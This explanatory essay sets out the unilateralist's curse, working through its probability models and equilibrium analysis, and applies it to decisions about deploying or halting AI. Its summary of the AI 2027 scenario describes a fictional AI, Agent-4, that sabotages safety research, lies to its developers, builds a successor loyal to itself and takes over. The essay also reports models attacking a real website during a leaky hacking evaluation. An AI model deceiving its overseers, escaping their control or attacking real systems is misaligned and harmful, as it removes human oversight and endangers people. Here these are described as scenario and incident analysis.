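# The unilateralist's curse and AI decisions that one actor can take alone

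## The argument and the decisions it is applied to

The unilateralist's curse is a bias that can arise when several actors can each take a step that affects everybody. If each follows its own estimate of whether the step would be good, the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides for all, and such steps happen more often than they should, even when every actor means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the problem with imagined cases, one of them about the climate.

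Suppose any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately, and nineteen decide against it. One concludes that the benefits of a cooler planet would outweigh the harms and releases the aerosols, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°C.

The twentieth nation need not be selfish. It may have studied the question as carefully as the other nineteen, and it may even be right. The problem is that the outcome depended on the most favourable of the twenty estimates, which is also the one most likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome for all, whatever the others want.

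### The steps of the argument

Any one of several actors can take the step alone. None of them knows its true value, so each relies on an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive, so the step happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, however low the others are. The highest estimate tends to exceed the true value, and by more when there are more estimates. A harmful step is therefore more likely to go ahead when many actors can take it than when only one can, even if they are all equally competent.

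In an invented example, five actors separately estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1, where zero means neither good nor bad. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.8 and +0.2. The average is exactly right, and four of the five correctly judge the step to be harmful, but the fifth takes it because its own estimate is positive, and everyone bears the harm.

Errors of caution do not make up for this. If the step were instead worth +1 and one actor wrongly thought it harmful, that actor would hold back, but the other four would see the benefit and any of them could take the step. The group would lose almost nothing from that mistake, whereas it suffers the full harm when one actor wrongly takes a harmful step.

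Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. On their reading, if people are more often right than wrong and their errors are unrelated, the group's average estimate moves closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest estimate moves further from it. Whether extra people help or hurt therefore depends on the rule for turning estimates into action, particularly the quota, which is the number of members who must approve a step. With a quota of one, the most optimistic member decides whether the step is taken.

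When a step needs everyone's agreement, any one actor can veto it, so the most pessimistic member decides. The same logic then works in the opposite direction, and good steps happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" an initiative and illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he was not released.

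An actor is decisive when its choice changes the outcome because nobody else has acted (or, in a veto case, blocked). The twentieth nation was decisive only because nineteen others had considered the same proposal and declined, and their refusals are evidence about its value. A naive actor ignores that evidence and acts whenever its own estimate is positive. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which actors become less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias.

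The argument applies even when the harm is reversible, though permanence makes the harm worse. If the others can undo the step, doing so still takes resources, some damage may occur before anyone notices, and the two sides may waste effort repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

### The winner's curse

Economists already knew of a closely related problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate outbids the rest. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and overpayment becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. Bostrom and colleagues hold that the two problems have the same structure, except that the actors in a unilateralist situation want what is good for everyone rather than just for themselves.

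A bidder who overpays bears the loss and has every reason to bid lower next time, but a nation that wrongly cools the planet shares the loss with all the others. If the step is irreversible, the nation may never get to apply the lesson.

### History and examples

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas first presented the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They cite a 2012 technical report by their colleague Stuart Armstrong that already had the name in its title. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the revised article in January 2016.

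Both versions include two historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. The example fits the argument only loosely. Austin wanted some hunting and a reminder of home, and does not seem to have been acting on a judgment about the common good. Nothing in the story shows that anyone else had considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

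The other example fits better because several parties could have revealed the same secret, most chose not to, and the one that did gave public-interest reasons. Bostrom and colleagues write that in the late 1970s four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite and fuelled the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. This example's outcome is harder to judge, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

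The 2016 article adds the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, and others who had realised the same thing may have done so too. When war broke out, he judged that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. This example is the closest to the mechanism in the model, because a well-meaning person acted on an estimate that he later thought was mistaken.

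These cases do not measure how strong the curse is. They are a few anecdotes, chosen because somebody acted, and cases in which everyone sensibly held back leave little record. Support for the argument comes from its logic, so it depends on the assumptions behind that logic.

### What the model assumes

Bostrom and colleagues build their basic model on five assumptions:

1. Any one actor suffices. Once one nation releases the aerosols, the refusals of the rest make no difference.
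2. The value of the step does not depend on who takes it.
3. All the actors aim at the common good, and disagree only about whether the step serves it.
4. Their errors are independent, so that one actor's mistake tells nothing about the next actor's.
5. Each actor follows its own estimate, without adjusting for the others.

The argument depends on some of these assumptions more than others, especially on the actors' errors being independent. If all twenty nations relied on the same flawed climate model and made exactly the same error, they would all reach the same verdict, so twenty would be no more dangerous than one. Partly shared errors weaken the curse without removing it. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and not to know exactly how many others share their position.

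The argument does not depend much on shared good intentions. It assumes them to isolate the effect, by showing that the bias appears even among altruists. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested actors may have interests that diverge from the common good, and may also overestimate what the step is worth to themselves. A company deciding whether to release a profitable product can have both problems. Their account leaves "the common good" broad. It depends partly on the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, but it may also include how that wellbeing is distributed, or things valuable in their own right.

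The assumption that it does not matter who acts is much easier to accept for sulfate in the stratosphere than for AI. A frontier lab, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day, may believe that a powerful system is safer in its own hands than in a rival's. Such a lab could build the system even if it thinks it best that nobody does, because it expects that somebody else otherwise will. Better estimates would not solve this problem, because it does not come from misjudging the value of building the system.

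### A branch point in *AI 2027*

The argument is strongest for decisions that are hard to undo. One such decision is a branch point, after which an AI scenario, or real events, could go in very different directions that are hard to reverse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, centres on a branch point.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system called Agent-4 for most of its research. In September 2027 the company finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. Adding random noise to copies of the system improves their results on some safety research, as if the system had been sabotaging that work, and tools that read its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks an internal memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*, and amid the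 outcry the White House amends an existing contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee.

The committee consists of OpenBrain's leadership and several government employees. *AI 2027* neither lists the members nor gives the number from each group. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the rival Chinese project, is only two months behind, so slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

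The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and one in which it votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Switching two votes would reverse either result. After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, humans have probably lost their last chance of control by the end of 2027, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. After the vote to slow down, researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build systems they can monitor. But the committee, by then enlarged to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, ends up controlling a superintelligence, which gives it power over humanity's fate.

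These endings are fiction, so they cannot show what a real slowdown would achieve. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the racing ending, which they found most plausible, and then asked what might most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They prefer the vote to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that path.

The scenario is more useful for showing where a unilateralist situation begins and ends. There is none within the committee, because a simple majority of the ten votes cast is six and no member can act alone. But European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China are all demanding a pause, and none of them has a vote. However carefully the ten members deliberate, their majority imposes a decision based on one estimate on the rest of the world, much as the twentieth nation did. The leak that led to the committee was also a lone act, by one of several people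 who could have gone to the press.

A scenario with a single leading company also understates the number of actors. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind it. The change reflects how close the real companies seemed at the start of 2026. With three companies near the front, a cautious decision by one company's committee no longer determines what the other two do.

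### Deploying and halting

Two kinds of unilateral action matter most for AI. The first, deploying a system, closely follows the original pattern. A lab decides that its model is safe enough and releases it, and people who had no part in the decision live with the effects. Outside testers may examine the model beforehand, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, companies have no obligation to listen to them, and the frontier labs make the final decision themselves. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model released with open weights, because anyone can run it once the developer has published its trained parameters.

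Decisions to halt an AI system are less uniform. A government can halt a system that someone else runs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. This resembles a veto case, at least for those two models, because one authority's judgment led to users losing access even in countries that had made no such judgment.

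A lab that stops only its own work has no such power. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts doubted any company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Some halts also require more than one actor to agree. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, where AI systems rapidly improve AI. Either government could prevent that kind of halt by refusing.

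The curse therefore affects halting in opposite ways, depending on whether a single actor can stop everyone or only itself. If it can stop everyone, the most pessimistic actor decides for the whole group. If it can stop only itself, the others still decide whether to continue, and when the actor that stopped did so because it was the most worried, those who remain are on average more optimistic than the original group.

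## How the risk grows with the number of actors

How often a harmful step goes ahead depends on how harmful it is, how many actors can take it and how accurately they judge its value. Bostrom and colleagues combine these factors in a simple probability model with naive actors, each of whom takes the step whenever they estimate its value to be positive.

### The model

The true value of the step is V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each actor sees only V* + d, where d is a random error drawn separately for each actor. F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x.

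Suppose the step is harmful. An actor wrongly approves of it if the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, so d must exceed −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The actor correctly declines with probability 1 − p. Nothing happens only if all N actors decline, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is therefore

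1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case V* = −1, with normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. A typical error is then about as large as the harm. A single actor correctly holds back with probability F(1) = 0.8413, and so wrongly approves 15.9% of the time. With four actors, the probability that all hold back is 0.8413 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so the risk is 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues say that the risk passes 50% with four actors, but strictly it does so only with the fifth.

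| Number of actors | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 82.2% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 96.8% | over 99.99% |

The risk approaches certainty as more actors join, as Bostrom and colleagues prove in a note to the 2013 working paper. If each actor has a probability p of taking the step, the probability that none of N actors takes it is (1 − p)^N, which approaches zero as N grows if p is above zero. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

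The risk falls sharply as the step gets worse. With five actors, it is 84.2% for a step worth −0.5, 10.9% for one worth −2 and 0.7% for one worth −3. The expected loss, which is the risk multiplied by the size of the harm, is greatest when V* is close to −1, because milder steps do little damage and actors rarely mistake much worse ones for good ones.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Real actors sometimes miss a whole category of harm. If each of the five had a 2% chance of doing so, the risk that someone would take the step would be at least 9.6%, however terrible the step was.

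### Why good steps suffer little

Adding actors makes it more likely that someone will take a good step, as well as a bad one. With V* = +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but a group of five all do so only about once in 10,000 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the expected value of leaving the decision to N naive actors by multiplying V* by the probability that somebody acts. With one actor, this is +0.84 for the good step and −0.16 for the harmful one. With five, it is almost exactly +1 for the good step and −0.58 for the harmful one. Adding four actors therefore raises the expected value by 0.16 for the good step and lowers it by 0.42 for the harmful one.

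Whether extra actors do harm overall therefore depends on the mix of proposals. If proposals worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average value per proposal is 0.34 with one actor and 0.21 with five. Adding a second actor does not change the average, because the gain on good proposals exactly cancels the loss on bad ones. Five naive actors would do better than one if more than about 73% of the proposals were good. The real proportion cannot be worked out from the model.

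### When any one actor can block

In a veto case, the step happens only if all the actors approve. A good step worth +1 looks good to each actor with probability 0.8413, so five actors all approve it with probability 0.8413⁵, or 0.422. At least one of them blocks it the other 57.8% of the time. All five approve a harmful step worth −1 only about once in 10,000 cases.

The bias towards acting and the bias towards blocking are equally strong if overestimates and underestimates of a given size are equally likely. Otherwise, either bias can be stronger than the other for the same number of actors.

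Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as a real example. Each of its five permanent members can veto any non-procedural resolution, and in the early years the Soviet Union often blocked new countries from joining the UN. The 57.8% figure doesn't estimate how often the Council wrongly blocks a good resolution, because its members have national interests and talk to each other. Still, they often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011 the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

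Most decisions lie between these extremes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems that may have minds, describes a hypothetical movement that any two advocates could start together. With this quota of two, if five advocates judge a movement whose true value is −1, the risk that at least two wrongly approve is 18.1%, not much more than for a single actor deciding alone. But a fixed quota gives less protection as the group grows, and with twenty advocates the risk is 84.9%.

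### When actors share their errors

The figures so far are for actors whose errors are independent, but real actors often read the same studies and make the same assumptions, so their errors are correlated.

Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, a statistics paper about comparing several treatments, use a standard method that also works here. It splits each actor's error into a part that everyone shares, U, and a private part, E. With correlation ρ between any two actors, the error is

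d = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × E,

where U and every E are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The total error is still as large as before. Once U has a fixed value, only the private parts vary, so the actors' decisions are independent and their probabilities multiply as in the basic model. The last step is to average the result over all possible values of U.

Take five actors, V* = −1 and a correlation of 0.5. An actor declines if its private error is below √2 − U.

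- If U is 0, each actor declines with probability 0.921, and the risk that somebody acts is 33.6%.
- If U is +1, the shared evidence is misleadingly favourable. Each actor declines with probability only 0.661, and the risk is 87.4%.
- If U is −1, the shared evidence is too gloomy, and the risk is 3.9%.

Averaging over the whole bell curve gives a 58.6% chance that nobody acts, so the risk that someone does is 41.4%. If the actors' errors are fully shared, the risk is 15.9%, the same as for a single actor.

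| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 53.9% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 15.9% |

Ivanchenko and Yamnenko's critical values show the same effect. If only one actor can take a step, its value must be −1.65 or lower to keep the risk to 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the value must be −2.23 or lower for five actors and −2.42 or lower for nine.

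Shared errors reduce the chance that at least one actor acts wrongly, but they make it far more likely that all of them are wrong. The chance that all five actors approve of the harmful step is 0.01% with independent errors, 1.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and 15.9% with fully shared errors. When errors are fully shared, no actor dissents to warn the others, and agreement among the five is no stronger evidence than one actor's opinion.

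### The effective number of actors

One way to express this is to ask how many independent actors would be equivalent to the correlated group. Statisticians have a formula for it, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of AI models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the size of the group and r the average correlation. Five actors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7.

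But this formula measures how much the group's average improves on a single estimate, and the curse depends on the highest estimate. Independent actors would produce a risk of 41.4% if there were 3.1 of them, so the five actors count as 3.1 for the curse. Twenty actors with the same correlation count as 1.9 for averaging and 6.1 for the curse. As more actors join, the count for the curse keeps rising, while the count for averaging can never exceed 2. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the general point that an effective count must state which quantity it applies to.

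Shared errors weaken remedies that rely on the group's combined judgment, such as majority voting, faster than they weaken the unilateralist's curse.

The correlation between AI labs' errors is hard to measure because labs make few major release decisions and may never learn which were right. The correlation between AI models' errors is easier to measure because researchers can give the models the same questions with known answers. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on the logical relationships between sentences, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

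Two other studies found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove their shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, a panel of 32 models was equivalent to about two independent votes, measured by whether their answers were right or wrong. Replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker ones could improve the panel, because the strongest models made the same mistakes.

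These results show that separate companies can build products that fail on the same inputs. They do not give a number for the labs, because labelling sentences is a much narrower task than deciding whether to release a powerful system, and a lab has staff, lawyers and investors as well as models.

### What AI labs share

Labs share some of their evidence. Several use a company called Irregular to test frontier models for dangerous hacking abilities before release. In one of its tests, a model had to help a malicious employee break into an invented company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the invented name turned out to match a real internet domain, and the test environment had unintended internet access. In a small number of runs, models attacked the real site.

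*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the developers whose models were involved. The four companies announced the incidents separately, and the public took them for independent breakouts. Anyone who raised their estimate of the danger after each announcement would have counted one supplier's mistake four times. That mistake led to real break-ins rather than wrong verdicts about safety, but a flawed test that made models look safer than they are could also reach several labs through a shared supplier.

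Staff also move between labs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to the data firm Zeki, 25% of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People take their methods and habits of thought with them, which should make the labs' errors more alike. But these moves could make the labs disagree more if people who worry about a lab's risks leave it for one that shares their concerns.

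Shared assumptions are harder for the actors themselves to notice. Suppose every lab believes that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. If that is false, all their estimates will be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

Labs may still reduce the risk by sharing evidence. The calculations above hold each actor's accuracy fixed while the correlation rises, but labs that pool their test results may also make smaller errors. Smaller errors would lower p, and therefore the risk for a group of any size.

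### Noisier estimates and repeated decisions

For a given number of actors, the risk in the basic model depends on the size of the harm relative to a typical error. If errors are half as large, a single actor wrongly approves of the step worth −1 only 2.3% of the time, and the risk with five actors falls from 57.8% to 10.9%. If errors are twice as large, a single actor is wrong 30.9% of the time, and the risk with five actors rises to 84.2%. Errors are likely to be largest for novel technologies, because there is little experience to check an estimate against.

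Small improvements in accuracy can help a lot in a large group. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult proposal 10% of the time. The chance that all ten correctly reject a harmful one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each organisation then asks its own staff and outsiders to look for flaws in its reasoning, and this cuts the error rate to 3% (an assumption, not a finding), the chance that all ten reject it rises to about 74%.

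Shared bias is a different problem from random error. If all five actors overestimate the step's value by an extra 0.5, perhaps because people tend to like their own ideas, the risk rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. Bostrom and colleagues note that such optimism is separate from the curse, since it would mislead a single actor too. Shared pessimism can partly offset the curse, but the risk still grows with the number of actors if large enough errors remain possible.

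Repeated decisions raise the risk in the same way as extra actors. If five actors each judge four separate harmful proposals, each worth −1, there are twenty chances for a mistake. The probability that at least one proposal goes ahead is 96.8%, the same as for twenty actors judging one proposal. This assumes that the errors in each judgment are independent. An actor that reconsiders an old proposal with the same evidence will mostly repeat its earlier judgment, which adds much less risk.

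*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same arithmetic for actors who could each end civilisation. If N actors each have an annual probability P of doing so, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). With ten actors and an annual probability of 0.1% each, the chance of surviving fifty years is about 61%. The calculation can also allow for actors with different probabilities. When the probabilities are small, one unusually careless actor who is ten times as likely as the others to cause the disaster adds about as much risk as ten ordinary ones, so a simple count of actors can be misleading.

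### When a step can be undone

Reversibility reduces the harm from a mistaken step but not the probability that somebody takes it. Suppose a quarter of the harm remains after the others undo the step, including the effort of undoing it. With five actors and V* = −1, the expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 expected from a single actor whose step nobody can undo.

Letting everyone act freely can be better if little enough harm remains after a bad step is undone. When steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five naive actors do better than one as long as undoing a bad step leaves less than about 38% of its harm. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* similarly concludes, without numbers, that freedom to act alone can be beneficial when the downsides are minor and easy to reverse.

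The outcome then depends largely on who can undo the step. If any one of the five actors can reverse it, and all keep their original estimates, bad steps will not last long. But each actor can then veto good steps too, and at V* = +1 at least one will wrongly reverse the step 57.8% of the time. Unless the actors learn from seeing the step in practice, giving each of them the right to undo it replaces a bias towards acting with a bias towards blocking.

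## What careful actors would do without consulting each other

A naive actor ignores what the others' refusals imply about the value of a step. A careful actor can allow for this without contacting anybody. When it estimates the step's value, it assumes that all the others have declined, because its own choice decides the outcome only if they have.

That supposition makes the step look worse. Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auctions, where economists call it bid shading. A careful bidder works out what the item would probably be worth if their bid won, and bids no more than that.

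The actor only has to work out what it would learn if the others refused to act, and it can do this alone, without knowing what they really think.

### How cautious each actor should be

Suppose every actor takes the step only if its estimate is above some threshold T. Naive actors set T at zero. Bostrom and colleagues look for the T that gives the best average result when everyone uses it.

Unlike the naive model, this requires an estimate of how good such steps usually are before anyone has studied a particular one. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the steps' true values follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so good and bad steps are equally common. Each actor's error also has mean zero and standard deviation 1.

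With two actors, the best threshold is 0.54. The reasoning for an actor whose estimate is exactly 0.54 goes as follows:

1. True values and errors vary by the same amount, so on average half of any estimate is error. On its own evidence, the actor should expect the step to be worth +0.27.
2. The actor then supposes that the other one has declined, which means that the other's estimate was below 0.54.
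3. This lowers the expected value from +0.27 to zero, so the actor has no reason to prefer acting to holding back.

With a higher estimate, the step would still look worthwhile after this correction. With a lower one, it would look harmful.

For N actors, the calculation gives each possible true value V a weight proportional to

g(V) × f(x − V) × F(T − V)^(N−1).

Here g(V) measures how common steps of value V are, and f(x − V) measures how likely the actor is to estimate x if the true value is V. The last factor is the probability that every other actor's estimate is below T. The best threshold is the estimate at which the weighted average of V is zero.

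The threshold rises quickly with the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues put it at 1, the size of a typical error, for four actors, and the same method gives about 1.13 for five. The table shows how these thresholds affect decisions about a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

| Number of actors | Best threshold | Harmful step goes ahead, naive actors | Harmful step goes ahead, careful actors | Good step missed, careful actors |
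|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 5% |

Five careful actors miss a good step about one time in twenty, whereas five naive actors almost never do. But the careful actors also avoid most of the harm. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five careful actors gain an average of 0.43 per proposal, compared with 0.21 for five naive actors and 0.34 for one actor alone.

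In this model, once everyone makes the correction, extra actors help instead of adding danger, because each brings new evidence and an actor takes the step only when its evidence is unusually favourable.

The same correction applies, with the signs reversed, when any one actor can block a step. Each actor should suppose that all the others approve of the step. With two actors, each should block it only if its estimate of the step's value is below −0.54, and with four, only if its estimate is below −1.

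### What an actor would have to know

To find the right threshold, an actor must know how many others could take the step, how they will decide, how common good steps are, how large the errors tend to be and whether the errors are independent.

A careful actor's best threshold depends heavily on the rule the other actors follow. Suppose there is one other actor and it is naive, so it declines only when its estimate is below zero. Its refusal is then strong evidence against the step, and the careful actor's best threshold rises from 0.54 to about 0.84. But if the other actor never takes such steps, its refusal is not evidence either way, and the best threshold falls to zero.

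In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers actors who have the same aims, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best rule they could all follow is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no single actor can improve the result by departing from it.

The proof relies on the actors being identical. If one actor changes its rule slightly, the effect on the expected result is the same as if all n actors made a change one nth as large. Since they already follow the best common rule, no small change by everyone can improve the result, so no small change by one actor can either. The expected result is also linear in any one actor's probabilities of acting, so a large change by one actor can't improve it either.

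So a well-meaning actor who trusts the others to be careful has no reason to act differently. The proof does not cover cases where actors doubt that the others are careful or disagree about the size of the errors.

Actors should also correct less when they share errors. If two actors rely on the same flawed study, the second one's refusal adds less evidence than an independent refusal would. If their errors are identical, they will always agree, so no correction is needed.

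An actor must also work out whether the others rejected a step or never considered it, as may have been the case with Thomas Austin's release of rabbits. An actor who assumes that the others always rejected it will be too cautious, but outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves conclude that the full calculation this method requires may typically be infeasible. People have limited powers of calculation and only roughly resemble the theory's ideal reasoners, and the value of a real step rarely comes as a single number. An actor could still apply the rough lesson by requiring a clear margin in favour of acting, and a wider one when more actors could take the step.

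### Why neither "follow your own evidence" nor "never act" is stable

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts a 1998 model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to analyse a simpler case in which careful actors do less well.

A step is equally likely to be good or bad. Each actor privately receives a signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct 75% of the time. Taking a bad step does as much harm as missing a good one, so an actor wants to go ahead if the step is more likely good than bad.

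Suppose three actors each plan to follow their own signal, and one receives a favourable signal. Its choice matters only if the other two decline, which they do only if their signals are unfavourable. In that case, two of the three equally reliable signals are unfavourable, and the probability that the step is good is only 25%. The actor should therefore hold back despite its own favourable signal.

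In general, if n actors each have signals with accuracy p, the probability that the step is good in this situation is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2)).

With 15 actors and 75% accuracy, it is about 1 in 1.6 million. Following one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium when there are three or more actors, because if everyone else did so, each actor would do better by doing something else.

It can't be right for every actor to always decline. If all the others decline whatever their signals are, an actor can learn nothing from their inaction. An actor with a favourable signal then has only its own evidence, which makes the step 75% likely to be good, so it should go ahead.

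"Never act" can be a stable plan if the actors' signals are too weak for the stakes. If taking a bad step is four times as bad as missing a good one, an actor needs to be 80% confident before acting. A signal with 75% accuracy can't provide that confidence, so no one wants to depart from the plan. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% confidence is enough, and an actor with a favorable signal would abandon the plan and act.

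### Acting some of the time

The stable plan lies between these two. Actors with unfavourable signals decline, and those with favourable signals act with some probability s. This is a mixed strategy, meaning the actor leaves its choice partly to chance.

An actor will randomise only if it expects acting and declining to turn out equally well. With equal stakes, this means that the step must look exactly as likely to be good as bad once the actor has allowed for the others' inaction. For 15 actors, the condition is

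3 × [(1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s)]^14 = 1.

The 3 comes from the actor's own favourable signal, which makes the odds 3 to 1 that the step is good. The fraction is the evidence from one other actor's inaction. If the step is good, that actor has a favourable signal with probability 0.75 and stays inactive with probability 1 − 0.75s. If the step is bad, it stays inactive with probability 1 − 0.25s. The combined evidence from the inaction of all 14 other actors must exactly cancel the favourable signal.

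Solving the equation gives s = 14.5%, so an actor with a favourable signal goes ahead about one time in seven. A bad step still happens 42.6% of the time because any of the 15 actors might take it. The group misses a good step 17.7% of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance of acting on a favourable signal | Bad step goes ahead | Good step missed | Bad step goes ahead if all are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
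| 1 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 43.7% | 10.8% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 14.5% | 42.6% | 17.7% | 98.7% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 42.3% | 19.2% | approaches 100% |

Careful actors do better than naive ones. With good and bad steps equally common, 15 naive actors get the outcome wrong 49% of the time, while 15 careful actors get it wrong 30% of the time. But a single actor deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. Although the other 14 actors add 14 pieces of evidence, the group would get the outcome wrong less often if only one of its members could act.

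This differs from the bell-curve model, where adding careful actors helped because an actor will occasionally see evidence so favourable that it outweighs everyone else's refusal. A high threshold reserves action for those occasions. In the signal model, all favourable signals are equally strong, so nobody can tell when to overrule the rest, and the actors can only limit how often they act. For a new technology, where no one has evidence that could settle the matter, the signal model may be the better guide.

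More accurate signals reduce both kinds of mistake. When signals are 90% accurate and the number of actors is very large, the group takes a bad step about 24% of the time and misses a good one about 8% of the time. Raising the stakes of one mistake makes it rarer but makes the other more common. If a bad step does twice as much harm as missing a good one and accuracy is 75%, a very large group takes the bad step about 18% of the time but misses the good one about 54% of the time.

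The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong's proof shows that when the best shared rule involves chance, one actor can change its randomised choices without changing the expected result. Suppose one of the 15 actors always follows a favourable signal while the others stay careful. The bad step goes ahead 55% of the time instead of 43%, but the group misses the good one only 5% of the time instead of 18%. These changes cancel out exactly in the average result.

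Departing from the rule in this way therefore does no harm on average if only one actor does it. If all 15 depart because each reasons that its own departure is harmless, they act just as naive actors would, and at least one will almost certainly take the bad step.

The actors could do better if they had different roles, as Armstrong also notes. If one actor follows its own signal and the other 14 never act, the group is wrong 25% of the time. This is also an equilibrium, because no actor can improve the result alone. But actors who cannot communicate have no obvious way to decide which of them should follow its signal, unless they already share a rule for choosing.

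### What the argument corrects

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Unilateralist's curse*, describes the probability of a harmful outcome as growing with the number of agents who act on "their own private judgment". That condition is essential but easy to miss. Popular accounts often suggest that enough well-meaning actors will almost inevitably cause harm. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics in Bostrom and colleagues' paper and objects only to informal discussions that leave the condition out.

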